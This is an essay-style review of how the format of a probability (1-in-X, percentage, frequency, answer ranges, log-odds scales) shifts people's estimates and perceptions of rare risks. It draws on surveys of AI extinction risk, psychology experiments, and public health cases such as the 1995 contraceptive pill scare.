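Anchoring on an example can improve an estimate, because the example also carries information. In the podcast, Karger asked the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed lower than 1 in a million. He then told her that the chance of death by lightning was about 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning, and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. He said the true figure was around 1 in 50,000.

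The example had raised her estimate at least fourteenfold and brought it much closer to the truth. But this was only one guess, and Karger pointed out that examples might not help on average. The improvement also depended on her knowing something about how stings compare with lightning. People know much less about how lightning compares with extinction from AI. Persoskie and Downs could call some of their participants' answers overestimates because the true rates of ordinary hazards are known, but FRI was asking whether extinction from AI is a rare event of that kind.

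Small probabilities are awkward to write as percentages, because the smallest whole number above zero on that scale is 1. As a percentage, 1 in 30 million becomes 0.0000033%, while in the 1-in-X format each further factor of ten adds one zero to X. Still, when the same public sample answered in percentages, the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.001%. Respondents were evidently able to use small percentages when the date was close, so at least some of them may really have meant that the risk by 2100 was a few percent.

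A person who thinks extinction is impossible, or not worth worrying about, can answer 0% in the percentage format. In the 1-in-X format they have to invent an enormous number, because no finite X gives a probability of zero. Rounding also affects the two formats differently. People who round to whole percentages turn 0.6% into 1%, and anyone whose estimate is below 0.5% has to choose between zero and an answer that is too high. In the 1-in-X format people are more likely to round to a power of ten, so a person hesitating between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million can change the estimate tenfold without feeling that much has changed.

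When people answer "50%", they often mean "I have no idea". *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?*, a 1999 paper by the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin, examined this habit. An even chance looks like the neutral answer when an event has only two outcomes, but it is a very alarming estimate for human extinction. The 1-in-X format makes this answer less tempting, since "1 in 2" sounds like a definite claim about a coin, but it doesn't give uncertain people a better way to express their uncertainty.

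Asking the question may also inflate the answer. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, written with FRI, Morris (2023) says that people usually treat very unlikely events as having zero probability but overweight them when asked about them, and calls this a "Heisenberg effect" of forecasting. If that is right, some of the graduates' 5% came from thinking about extinction for the first time, which would have affected their answers in any format.

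### Whether experts would do the same

The graduates had probably thought little about extinction before the survey, so their answers may have been unusually easy to move. An FRI employee, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, thought the effect was probably weaker among the tournament's main participants, because most of the experts already had views on extinction and superforecasters should be more fluent with probabilities than educated members of the public. The employee added that FRI had considered many framing effects when it designed the tournament but hadn't spent much time on this one, and that the size of the effect had surprised everyone.

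The reader who had raised the problem agreed that experts would be affected less and superforecasters less still, but pointed out that an effect much smaller than a drop of nearly six orders of magnitude could still be large. Switching formats might lower the superforecasters' estimates by three orders of magnitude and the experts' by four. The median estimates for extinction from AI by 2100 were 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts. After those reductions, they would be about 1 in 260,000 and 1 in 330,000. The experts' median, originally about eight times the superforecasters', would then be slightly lower than theirs.

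These reductions are hypothetical, and superforecasters might not move so far, since they used very small percentages without prompting. Their median for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, or 1 in a million. But superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a year or two and mostly have middling probabilities. Nobody has checked whether events they give a 1-in-a-million chance happen that often. AI researchers' expertise in AI doesn't protect them against anchoring either.

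Karger said in September 2024 that FRI had not yet tried the 1-in-X version on superforecasters or domain experts. A year earlier, Morris had announced a project on low probabilities. FRI planned to test whether good forecasters contradict themselves when they judge very small probabilities, and whether they are accurate in simulated worlds where the researchers know the true answer. It also wanted to try comparative questions, such as whether a risk is higher or lower than the risk of a lightning strike.

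By the time of the podcast, FRI had forecasts from a few hundred people in an experiment led by Pavel Atanasov, a forecasting researcher. Some ways of asking were producing more accurate answers, though Karger didn't know whether that would hold up. Such experiments can use deaths from lightning or falling fridges because those deaths have been counted. Moving from these risks to AI is harder, and Karger suggested doing it gradually, for example by asking for the chance that lightning will kill a random person in 50 years' time. That question has a base rate (a frequency in past cases), but a less reliable one.

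### Scales for chances below 1%

A researcher can ask people to mark a probability on a line instead of writing a number. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes medical experts who tried this, among other methods, when they had to supply several thousand probabilities for a computer model of oesophageal cancer. The line was labelled only at 0, 0.5 and 1, and the experts were uncomfortable having so little to go by. They had to mark all the probabilities for one variable on the same line, which seemed to bias them towards pleasingly spaced marks. For another method, they had to imagine a hundred patients with certain characteristics. This was also hard, because the cancer is rare in the Netherlands and a doctor may never see a hundred such patients.

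An ordinary line from 0 to 100% is even worse for rare events. On a 10-centimetre line, 1% is one millimetre from the end and 0.1% is about a hair's breadth from it. In 2000, Steven Woloshin and Lisa Schwartz, two doctors who studied how people understand medical risks, published with colleagues a scale that addresses this problem. It also runs from 0 to 100%, but a drawing of a magnifying glass enlarges the part below 1% and spaces it logarithmically. If each factor of ten takes up one centimetre in the enlarged part, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million are three centimetres apart, instead of a tenth of a millimetre.

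The magnified scale lets people who think in percentages give a very small answer without counting zeros, and it keeps the middle of the range in view. It may also anchor them, since magnifying the low end suggests that the answer belongs there. That does no harm when everyone knows the hazard is rare. For AI risk, serious people give estimates on both sides of 50%, so a fair scale would presumably also have to magnify the range above 99%, which would make it resemble a log-odds scale.

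A reader of Morris's post suggested asking in two steps. The respondent first picks an order of magnitude, such as 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and then gives a more exact answer within that range. Respondents don't need to know anything about lightning, but the list of ranges has to stop somewhere, and FRI's follow-up suggests that some people will pick whichever range is at the bottom.

The same reader proposed showing people what their answers imply. If someone gives 1% to extinction from biological causes and 0.8% to extinction from natural pandemics, the survey could show them that this attributes 80% of the biological risk to natural pandemics, then let them revise. This check can reveal contradictions in any answer format, but it can't show whether the estimates are too high or too low overall, because dividing both by a million would leave the 80% share unchanged.

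### Ready-made answers

Surveys often avoid blank boxes altogether and offer a list of ranges. The Harvard survey of March 2026 did this. Its audience had come to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of roughly 180 people there, 89 completed the survey both before and after the talk. They chose among seven answers, each with a description in words:

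| Answer | Description | Width in points | Width in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | very unlikely or impossible | 5 | unlimited |
| 5–20% | unlikely | 15 | 2.25 |
| 20–40% | possible but unlikely | 20 | 1.42 |
| 40–60% | roughly a coin flip | 20 | 1.17 |
| 60–80% | more likely than not | 20 | 1.42 |
| 80–95% | very likely | 15 | 2.25 |
| Above 95% | near certain | 5 | unlimited |

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* asked people to choose from a list of percentage ranges with descriptions. Before the talk, the median answer was "40–60%". The list could not have detected a drop like the one in FRI's survey, because 4% and 1 in 15 million both fall in the lowest range, which is counted as 2.5% when calculating averages. The descriptions may also push answers upwards, because someone who puts the risk at 3% and finds that terrifying has to tick a box that says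 "very unlikely or impossible".

Five of the seven answers are above 20%, and the middle one, a coin flip, is also what a person with no idea might choose. Only 17% of the audience said they were very or completely confident in their estimates, so some of those who chose the coin flip were probably expressing ignorance. But the list can't fully explain such a high median, since anyone who thought the risk was below 20% had two answers to choose from, and 57% of the audience chose 40% or more.

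Soares and his co-author, the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin, caution against comparing this median directly with the AI researchers' 5%. Besides the differences already mentioned, they point out that only some of the audience filled in the survey, and that the researchers may also have been a selected group. The researchers' knowledge of the technical difficulties could make them more worried than other people, but having chosen a career in AI, they may also be inclined to think that the dangers are manageable. Before the talk, audience members who knew more about the arguments did not give significantly different estimates from those who knew less.

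The ranges also distort the changes the survey measured. After the talk, the median answer rose to "60–80%". If we take the midpoint of each range, a move from 50% to 70% is 20 points but only 1.22 bits. A move from the lowest answer to the next, from 2.5% to 12.5%, is only 10 points but about 2.48 bits. The study's average rise of 6 percentage points therefore gives the most weight to people who were already near the middle.

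### Wording in the survey of AI researchers

The AI researchers wrote in their own numbers, which avoids the problem of ranges, but their survey asked about extinction in several ways. In its 2022 round, one question asked about the long-run effects of AI that can do every task better than people. The median probability for the outcome "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%. The organisers worried that "extremely bad" was ambiguous, since it might include disasters well short of extinction, so they added two questions that mentioned extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment explicitly:

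- If the cause was AI advances in general, the median was 5%.
- If the cause was humans' inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10%.

The explicit wording didn't lower the estimate, which suggests that most researchers had already read "extremely bad" as something close to extinction. The second result is stranger, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so nobody can give it a higher probability than AI-caused extinction overall without contradicting themselves.

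Each researcher may still have been consistent, because different people answered the two questions. The organisers also noted that the median was close to the divide between those who said 5% and those who said 10%. When most people give round numbers, a median can only jump from one round number to the next. If 52% of a group answer 5% or less and everyone else answers 10% or more, the median is 5%. If that share falls to 48%, the median is 10%.

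A difference of a few people between two groups can therefore double the published figure. Mentioning loss of control may also have made extinction easier to imagine, but we can't tell from the two medians how much of the difference came from that rather than from chance. In log-odds the difference is 1.08 bits, about the same as the revision Carlsmith published in 2022.

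## How readers judge the same probability in different formats

Someone who reads a risk estimate has to decide whether the number is large or small. To study this, psychologists write the same probability in different formats, show each version to a different group and ask how likely or worrying the risk seems. Most of their experiments are about illness, violence or money, so applying the results to human extinction takes some guesswork.

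### The 1-in-X effect

In *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities* (2011), Pighin, Savadori and colleagues asked 63 patients on an Italian maternity ward to imagine a trip to Kenya. Some read that the risk of catching malaria there was 1 in 200, and the others read that it was 5 in 1,000, which is also 0.5%. On a scale from 1 to 7, the 1-in-200 group rated the probability 3.8 on average and the 5-in-1,000 group rated it 3.1, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. The 1-in-200 group was also more worried (5.2 against 4.2), although both groups thought malaria equally severe.

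The researchers called this the "1-in-X effect" and ran six more experiments:

| Risk | People | Average rating, first format | Average rating, second format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis A | 80 | 1 in 200: 3.9 | 5 in 1,000: 2.9 |
| Down syndrome | 100 | 1 in 12: 7.5 | 10 in 120: 6.2 |
| Down syndrome | 66 | 3 in 48: 3.9 | 10 in 160: 3.7 |
| Domestic violence | 87 | 2 in 5: 5.0 | 40 in 100: 4.9 |
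| Malaria, with an analogy | 81 | 1 in 200: 3.7 | 5 in 1,000: 3.1 |
| Down syndrome, no picture | 192 in all | 1 in 10: 7.4 | 10 in 100: 5.6 |
| Down syndrome, with a picture | (same experiment) | 1 in 10: 5.9 | 10 in 100: 6.0 |

(Ratings above 5.5 are on an 11-point scale, and the rest are on a 7-point scale.)

The differences in the third and fourth rows are too small to distinguish from chance, so the effect seems to require a numerator of 1. Asking people to imagine drawing a red ball from a jar didn't remove the effect, but showing them a picture with an icon for each person did. The picture lowered the rating of "1 in 10" a good deal and hardly changed the rating of "10 in 100", which suggests that the 1-in-X format makes a risk look larger than it is.

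Pighin and colleagues also gave the malaria question to 56 doctors, whose average rating was 4.5 for both versions. Doctors may not be subject to the effect, but the experiment was too small to establish this, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference (−0.7 to +0.7) just includes the difference found among the patients.

Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues (2014) got weaker results in *Decisive Evidence on a Smaller-Than-You-Think Phenomenon*. Three of their five replications showed no significant effect. When they pooled their data with the original experiments, for a total of 1,131 people, the average effect was 0.42 standard deviations. This means a random reader of the 1-in-X version would give a higher rating than a random reader of the other version about 62% of the time. People who were good with numbers were no less affected.

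The format can also change what people do with real money. Pighin, Bogani and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of the 1-in-X numerical format on choices*, gave British participants £1 each. Participants could either lose 5 pence for certain or enter a lottery with a 5% chance of losing the whole pound, which also costs 5 pence on average. In a version that described the lottery tickets, 29% chose the lottery when the chance of losing was written as "1 in 20", and 46% chose it when it was written as "5 in 100".

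The researchers then raised the certain loss to 6 pence, which made the lottery the better deal. Of those who read "1 in 20", 45% still chose to lose the 6 pence, compared with 27% of those who read "5 in 100". At 7 pence the difference disappeared, so the format mattered only when the two options were close in value.

The format also affects how people judge changes in a risk. The same paper describes an experiment by Suk and colleagues in which people chose between two charity campaigns. One would cut the death rate from an illness "from 1 in 181 to 1 in 667", and the other "from 55 in 10,000 to 15 in 10,000". The reductions are the same, but more people chose the first campaign, and it received larger donations on average. Similarly, a fall in someone's estimate of AI risk from 1 in 20 to 1 in 40 might sound like more progress than a fall from 5% to 2.5%.

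### Percentages and frequencies

In 2000, Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor published experiments in which experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists read an expert's assessment of a mental patient, "Mr. Jones". Some read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, and others that similar patients had a 20% chance of committing one. *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making* (Slovic, Peters and colleagues, 2005) reports that 41% of the first group refused to discharge him, compared with 21% of the second. The odds of refusal were 2.6 times as high in the group given the frequency as in the group given the percentage.

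In follow-up studies, the percentage version brought to mind one person who was unlikely to hurt anyone, while the frequency version led to images like "Some guy going crazy and killing someone."

The result did not hold for all clinicians. Monahan, Heilbrun and colleagues (2002), in *Communicating violence risk*, surveyed 226 clinical psychologists interested in forensic work. Frequencies and a vivid description of the violence each made the psychologists more cautious, but only if they worked in forensic facilities.

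Members of the public also tend to find frequencies more alarming than percentages. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (Freeman and colleagues, 2021) reports that people surveyed about the risk of dying from COVID-19 rated it higher when they saw it as a frequency, including "1 in X", than as a percentage. *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects* (2026) reports the same pattern for three of four imaginary medicines. Participants in that study rated their own risk well above the figure they had just read, partly because the answer scale accepted only whole percentages, even though two of the stated risks were 0.1% and 0.01%.

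People don't necessarily understand a probability better in the format that frightens them more. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (Raftery, 2014) describes an experiment by Susan Joslyn and a colleague in which people understood a weather forecast better as a probability, such as a 10% chance, than as a frequency, such as 1 time in 10. Earlier research had suggested the opposite.

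Frequencies are harder to use for an event that can happen only once. Mr. Jones belonged to a group of similar patients, but there is no group of similar planets where AI will destroy 5 out of every 100. A writer could refer to 5 in 100 possible futures, but readers may find these harder to picture than a violent man leaving a hospital, and the phrase might alarm them no more than "5%" would.

### Neglected denominators and vivid images

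Psychologists have two main explanations for these results. The first, denominator neglect, is that people focus on the number of bad outcomes and pay too little attention to the total, so "20 out of 100" feels like 20 acts of violence. The second, the vivid-imagery account, is that a format alarms people when it makes the outcome easy to picture. Both explanations fit the judgments about Mr. Jones, but only denominator neglect implies that "10 in 100" should always look larger than "1 in 10".

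The best-known evidence for denominator neglect comes from an experiment with jelly beans. Veronika Denes-Raj and Seymour Epstein offered people a dollar if they drew a red bean from a bowl. Many preferred a bowl with 7 red beans in 100 to one with 1 in 10. They knew the odds were worse, but said they felt they had a better chance with more red beans.

In 1997, Kimihiko Yamagishi found something similar for causes of death. Participants rated the riskiness of well-known causes from 0 to 25, with death rates given per 100 people in one session and per 10,000 in another. The most striking result, reported in *How to make a risk seem riskier* (Bonner and Newell, 2008), is that participants rated cancer as riskier when told that it killed 1,286 people in 10,000 than when told that it killed 24.14 in 100. The first risk is a little over half as large as the second, or 1.1 bits lower in log-odds.

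Pinto-Prades and colleagues studied the risk of death people would accept from a medical treatment. Participants would accept a risk of up to 37.1% when it was given per 100 people, but only up to 17.6% when it was given per 1,000.

Bonner and Newell tested whether people neglect a period of time in the same way. They asked 48 Australian students to rate 11 causes of death twice, about a week apart. Each student saw deaths per day one time and deaths per year the other, and the order varied between students. All 11 causes seemed riskier when the figures were per year. For car accidents, the average rating rose from 13.1 to 16.4 out of 25 when "6 every day" became "2,200 every year". But 18 of the 48 students gave higher ratings to the daily figures overall.

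In the 1-in-X effect, people tend to find 1 in 200 more worrying than 5 in 1,000, which is the opposite of what would happen if they ignored the denominators. Reviews can mislead on this point. Schneider, Kerr and colleagues (2023), in *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis*, cite work by Denes-Raj to say that people see "1 in 20" as less risky than "10 in 200", but do not mention the experiments that found the reverse.

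Differences in method could explain some of the conflict. The jelly-bean participants saw both bowls at once, while each maternity patient saw only one format. Yamagishi stated the denominator only at the start of each session, so participants may have stopped thinking about it.

*From group diffusion to ratio bias* (Price and Matthews, 2009) argues that people neglect whichever number stands out less. Price and Matthews asked students for their gut feeling about a health threat, such as bacteria in a restaurant meal, with a stated probability of 1% or 20%. The students felt safer when more people had eaten there, although the probability was the same. People also thought they were less likely to be selected in a lottery when more people were playing. The effect disappeared when the question also gave the number of people expected to be selected. When a question about a health threat gave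 the number of people expected to be affected but not the total exposed, a larger number made people feel less safe.

This can't fully explain the 1-in-X effect, since both numbers are visible in "1 in 200", and "3 in 48" did not look larger than "10 in 160". The 1 itself seems to matter, perhaps because one person is easy to imagine. *Understanding the 1-in-X format effect in risk communication* (Savadori and Pighin, 2025) reports ten experiments on why the effect occurs. "1 in 50" didn't produce more empathy than "20 in 1,000", but participants found it easier to visualise and could more easily think of real-life examples. Savadori and Pighin conclude that this causes the effect. But the effect was no different for COVID-19 than for an obscure infection that few people could picture, so their explanation is in some doubt.

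The experimental results are more consistent about which format is least alarming. *Frequency or total number?* (Jie, 2022) found that people perceived the lowest COVID-19 risk when the infection rate was given as a decimal such as 0.0001, and a higher risk when they read the total number of cases. An estimate of AI risk therefore probably sounds mildest as a percentage, more alarming as "1 in X", and most alarming as the number of deaths it implies.

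### How much a small probability counts in a decision

People may understand a probability perfectly well and still give it too much or too little weight when they choose. In 1992, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated these weights for prospect theory, their model of how people make risky choices. They asked 25 graduate students to choose between gambles and certain amounts of money. For a possible loss with probability $p$, the weight was

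$$w(p) = \frac{p^{0.69}}{\left(p^{0.69} + (1-p)^{0.69}\right)^{1/0.69}}$$

For gains, the exponent was 0.61 in place of 0.69.

For a 1% chance of a loss, $0.01^{0.69}$ is 0.0417 and $0.99^{0.69}$ is 0.9931, which add up to 1.0348. Raising this sum to the power 1/0.69 gives 1.051, and 0.0417 divided by 1.051 is 0.040. The 1% chance therefore counts about as much as a 4% chance would if people weighted probabilities at face value. They may still believe that the probability is 1%.

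Giving too much weight to small probabilities explains why many people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. But the smallest probability in the experiment was 1%, so the results don't show that people overweight every tiny risk. When Kahneman and Tversky introduced prospect theory in 1979, they warned that people may either overweight extremely unlikely events or ignore them, and that this makes their behaviour at probabilities near zero hard to predict.

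### A straight line in log-odds

Twenty years later, Hang Zhang and Laurence Maloney compared distortions of probability across many kinds of task, in a review called *Ubiquitous Log Odds*. People had chosen between gambles, estimated the proportion of black dots in a picture, guessed how often each letter appears in English and said how confident they were in their answers. In each case, plotting the distorted probability against the true one on log-odds scales gave something close to a straight line. If $\pi$ is the distorted probability and $L(p)$ is the log-odds of $p$, the line is

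$$L(\pi) = \gamma\, L(p) + (1-\gamma)\, L(p_0)$$

The slope $\gamma$ is the number of bits by which a person's judged log-odds change when the true log-odds change by one bit. A slope of 1 means there is no distortion, and a slope below 1 means probabilities seem closer together than they are.

The crossover point $p_0$ is the probability that people judge correctly. When the slope is below 1, people overestimate probabilities below $p_0$ and underestimate those above it. For estimates of letter frequency, the crossover was around 4%, roughly how often each letter would appear if all 26 were equally common.

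Suppose, for illustration, that someone has a slope of 0.6 and a crossover of 40%. A true probability of 1% has log-odds of −6.63 bits. Multiplying by 0.6 gives −3.98, and 0.4 times the log-odds of 40% adds another −0.23. The total is −4.21 bits, or 5.1%. The same calculation for other probabilities gives results similar to Tversky and Kahneman's formula, except at the very bottom:

| Stated probability | Weight for losses (Tversky and Kahneman) | Straight line in log-odds |
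|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 4,700 |
| 1% | 4.0% | 5.1% |
| 5% | 11.1% | 12.7% |
| 50% | 45.4% | 46.0% |
| 99% | 94.5% | 93.1% |

The straight line also explains why the same difference in percentage points can seem larger at the ends of the scale. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy for the calibration* notes that people find it easier to tell 0.99 from 1 than 0.50 from 0.51. This is roughly what would happen if they perceived log-odds, since a difference of one percentage point is only 0.06 bits in the middle of the scale and more near the ends.

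Perceived log-odds are still distorted. If their slope against the true log-odds is 0.6, a tenfold change in a small probability feels like a fourfold change. Zhang and Maloney found that the slope and crossover varied from task to task and from person to person, so no single formula can correct every reader's impression. In *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty Underlies the Distortion*, most of the 22 participants overestimated small proportions, but a few underestimated them.

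### Rare events learned from experience

People who learn about a risk from experience often underweight rare events. Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev showed this in 2004 with two groups of students. One group read descriptions of two options. The other learned about the same options by pressing buttons on a screen, where each press showed one random outcome. These students could press as often as they liked before making a single choice that counted.

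In one problem, the options were a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. Of the students who read the description, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who had pressed the buttons.

Most students stopped after about 15 presses, split between the two options. Someone who tries a gamble seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing an outcome with a 10% probability. In 2018, Dirk Wulff and colleagues analysed more than 70,000 choices from studies of this kind and found that small samples were the largest cause of the gap between choices based on description and choices based on experience. Some of the gap remained even when the samples were accurate, so people also seem to weigh the two kinds of information differently.

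Readers of an AI risk estimate have both a description of the risk and their own experience. They might overweight the description, which is the estimate itself. But they have also used AI for years without a catastrophe, which could lead them to dismiss the estimate. Those years are very weak evidence against it, for the same reason that arms deliveries to Ukraine without a nuclear launch are weak evidence that the deliveries were safe. The evidence is weaker still for extinction, because nobody could ever have experienced it.

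### Emotional outcomes and probability neglect

Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee's 2001 paper *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* tested whether probability matters less when the outcome stirs strong feelings. They asked some participants to imagine an experiment that carried some chance of a painful but harmless electric shock, and to say how much they would pay to avoid it. Others faced a possible loss of $20 instead.

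| Outcome | Median payment to avoid a 1% chance | Median payment to avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |
| Loss of $20 | $1 | $18 |

People would pay only $3 more to avoid a 99% chance of an electric shock than to avoid a 1% chance, although the two probabilities are 98 percentage points, or 13.3 bits of log-odds, apart. A similar pattern appeared with a pleasant outcome. Most people preferred $50 to a kiss from their favourite film star when they were certain to get whichever they chose, but most preferred the kiss when they had only a 1% chance of getting their choice.

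Emotion may not be the whole explanation. In 2010, Peter McGraw, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov pointed out that a person can easily multiply $20 by 1% but can't do the same with a shock. They found that people were less sensitive to probability for non-monetary outcomes, even when those outcomes were no more emotional than the money.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term "probability neglect" in 2002 for the tendency to focus on how bad an outcome would be and hardly consider how likely it is. He asked law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. For some the risk was 1 in a million, and for others it was 1 in 100,000. With a plain description of the cancer, the average payment for the tenfold larger risk was less than three times as high. With a gruesome description, it was less than twice as high. (What people ought to pay for such reductions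 is a separate question.)

Slovic and colleagues offer this as a reason public fear of nuclear power doesn't subside when experts say an accident is very unlikely. If human extinction has a similar effect, lowering an estimate from 5% to 0.5% may hardly reassure someone who is already frightened. Someone who feels nothing about extinction may be no more moved by 5% than by 0.5%.

### Telling 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 10 million

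Even without strong emotions, people have trouble judging a very small probability by itself. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful* (2001), Howard Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Kahneman had three groups read about a chemical plant that might release a deadly gas. One group read that the yearly chance of a fatal accident was 1 in 100,000, another 1 in 1 million and the third 1 in 10 million. All three groups judged the plant about equally risky.

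The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of 100, or 6.6 bits. Tversky and Kahneman's formula gives the highest 24 times the weight of the lowest. The formula fails here because each participant saw only one figure and had nothing to compare it with. Someone who saw both figures could tell which plant was safer, but might still not know whether either was safe.

The researchers then looked for comparisons that would help people tell the probabilities apart. Adding the probability of dying in a car accident was not enough. People began to distinguish the probabilities when they read richer descriptions of several accident risks at different points on the scale, which let them draw on their own feelings about those situations.

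In Freeman and colleagues' interviews about COVID-19, seven out of eight people found a comparison with seasonal flu useful, but five out of six thought a comparison with the risk of accidental injury was irrelevant. Interviewees tended to think of a risk in terms of a person, such as someone elderly with a heart condition. Some misread "75% of people have a higher risk than you" as a 75% risk.

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey also gave people comparisons, in the form of a list of rare events. That list may have lowered people's own estimates, whereas the chemical-plant experiments fixed the probability and the comparisons only helped people understand it. For a reader who already has an estimate of AI risk, the nearest equivalent to seasonal flu may be another global disaster, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war. But the probabilities of those disasters are also uncertain, and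 most readers have no personal experience of them.

### Whether readers can use a logarithmic scale

A chart that shows both 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million needs a logarithmic scale, like the magnified part of Woloshin and Schwartz's scale. In 2020, newspapers printed logarithmic graphs of COVID-19 deaths, which made it a practical question whether the public can read such scales.

Alessandro Romano and colleagues showed Americans the same epidemic death figures on either a linear or a logarithmic graph, then asked which of two weeks had seen more deaths. Of those shown the linear graph, 84% answered correctly, compared with 41% of those shown the logarithmic one. The logarithmic group also made worse predictions about the epidemic, and the two groups differed in how worried they were and which policies they supported.

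William Ryan and Ellen Evers found similar problems in their experiments. People who saw logarithmic graphs underestimated how fast cases of a disease would increase, thought the disease less dangerous and were less willing to take precautions. A short lesson on reading the graphs reduced these effects but did not remove them.

The choice of graph may affect opinions less than comprehension. In a Canadian experiment, Semra Sevi and colleagues found that the choice made no difference to support for confinement measures, presumably because people had already made up their minds about the lockdown.

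All three teams used counts that grew over time. On a logarithmic graph, a rise from 1,000 deaths to 10,000 takes up the same space as a rise from 10 to 100, so an accelerating epidemic can look as if it is slowing down. On a logarithmic scale of probabilities, the more likely mistake is to think a small risk is large. If the scale runs from 0.01% to 100%, a risk of 12% appears more than three-quarters of the way up.

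Of the 29 people Freeman and colleagues interviewed, including health professionals, 21 were confused by a scale like this or thought it misrepresented the risks. One complained, "The 12% has been manipulated to look higher!" When the researchers discussed a linear scale that stopped well short of 100%, six out of seven people accepted it, as long as the chart made the cut-off clear. A shortened scale works for COVID-19, where the risk of death after infection rarely exceeds 30%, but it would leave out the highest estimates of AI risk, which go up to 99.99%.

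A log-odds scale would also have room for those high estimates. If it ran from 1 in a million at the bottom to 999,999 in a million at the top, 50% would be in the middle and 12% would be 43% of the way up. The interviewee who objected to the logarithmic scale would probably object to this one too.

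## How public health bodies report rare harms

Drug regulators and health services regularly tell the public about small risks. Many of their rules for doing so come from cases in which a correct number misled people.

### The 1995 pill scare

On 19 October 1995, Britain's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that "third-generation" contraceptive pills carried twice the older pills' risk of blood clots in the veins. It sent 190,000 letters to doctors, pharmacists and public health directors, and the media covered the warning heavily. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer (2009) give the absolute figures behind the warning in *Risk Communication*. The last column of the table shows the regulator's revised rates from *Combined hormonal contraceptives and venous thromboembolism* (2014), converted to the same denominator.

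| | Clots per 20,000 women, figures for 1995 | The same, as 1 in X | Clots per 20,000 women a year, 2014 figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pill, not pregnant | 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 4 |
| Second-generation pill | 3 | 1 in 6,667 | 10–14 |
| Third-generation pill | 6 | 1 in 3,333 | 18–24 |
| Pregnant | 12 | 1 in 1,667 | not given |

The relative increase in risk was 100%, but the absolute increase was only 3 in 20,000, or 0.015 percentage points. Log-odds would have obscured how small the absolute increase was, as the relative figure did, because doubling any small risk adds about one bit. A woman who stopped taking a third-generation pill out of fear and became pregnant doubled her risk of a clot.

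In the following year, by Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer's count, there were 26,000 additional conceptions and 13,600 additional abortions, which cost the health service about £46 million. The Independent reported an estimate of 30,000 conceptions and 10,000 abortions. *Health information and health outcomes* (Del Bono, Francesconi and Best, 2011) compared outcomes on either side of the date of the warning and found that conceptions rose by about 7% and abortions by about 9%, mostly among women under 25 and of lower socioeconomic status.

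*The impact of the October 1995 'pill scare' on oral contraceptive use* (1997) found from doctors' records that the number of women with a prescription hardly changed, and that most of the change in use was a switch from third- to second-generation pills. This complicates the usual account that frightened women simply stopped taking the pill. Some of the pregnancies may have come from switching incorrectly, or from women who had a prescription but didn't take the pills.

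Four days after the warning, the government's Chief Medical Officer told readers of *Anatomy of a Pill scare* (Calman, 1995) that the risks of all contraceptive pills were small, that the risks of pregnancy were "far higher" and that women should finish their current course. But he gave no absolute figures, and the only number he attached to the risk was "twice". Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer think the full figures might have prevented many unwanted pregnancies, which is plausible, though nobody could test it.

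The committee still had a reason to warn people. The 1995 figures imply that if a million women switched from third- to second-generation pills, they would have about 150 fewer clots a year. The estimated relative risk has also stayed fairly close to the 1995 figure. The 2014 review put the third-generation risk at 1.5 to 2 times that of the older pills, although Del Bono and colleagues wrote that later evidence had disproved the 1995 findings. The absolute rates changed much more. The regulator attributed this mainly to better diagnosis and reporting and to rising obesity. The gap between the two types of pill is now about 8 to 10 in 20,000.

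Health bodies concluded that they should give relative and absolute risks together. An absolute risk can also mislead on its own. Before the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, officials said only that the chance of a large earthquake was low. Schneider and colleagues point out that it was also 100 to 1,000 times higher than normal for the region.

### Odds ratios and relative risks

Medical studies often report an odds ratio, which is the odds of harm in one group divided by the odds in another. One reason is that researchers usually investigate a rare harm with a case-control study, which starts with people who have already suffered the harm and compares them with healthy people.

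Suppose 20,000 women take each type of pill, and 3 second-generation users and 6 third-generation users have clots. Researchers find all nine patients and compare them with 40 healthy women, 20 from each group. In this sample, 6 of the 26 third-generation users have clots (23%), compared with 3 of the 23 second-generation users (13%). These percentages don't measure the risk of a clot, because recruiting more healthy women would lower both. But the odds are 6 to 20 and 3 to 20, and their ratio is 2, as it is among all 40,000 women.

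If the baseline risk is $p_0$ and the odds ratio is $R$, the higher risk and the relative risk are

$$p_1 = \frac{R\,p_0}{1 - p_0 + R\,p_0} \qquad \frac{p_1}{p_0} = \frac{R}{1 - p_0 + R\,p_0}$$

When $p_0$ is small, the denominator is close to 1 and the relative risk is close to the odds ratio. The table shows what happens when the odds double.

| Baseline risk | Risk after the odds double | Relative risk | Risk if the probability doubled |
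|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015% (3 in 20,000) | 0.030% | 2.00 | 0.030% |
| 1% | 1.98% | 1.98 | 2% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 1.90 | 10% |
| 20% | 33.3% | 1.67 | 40% |
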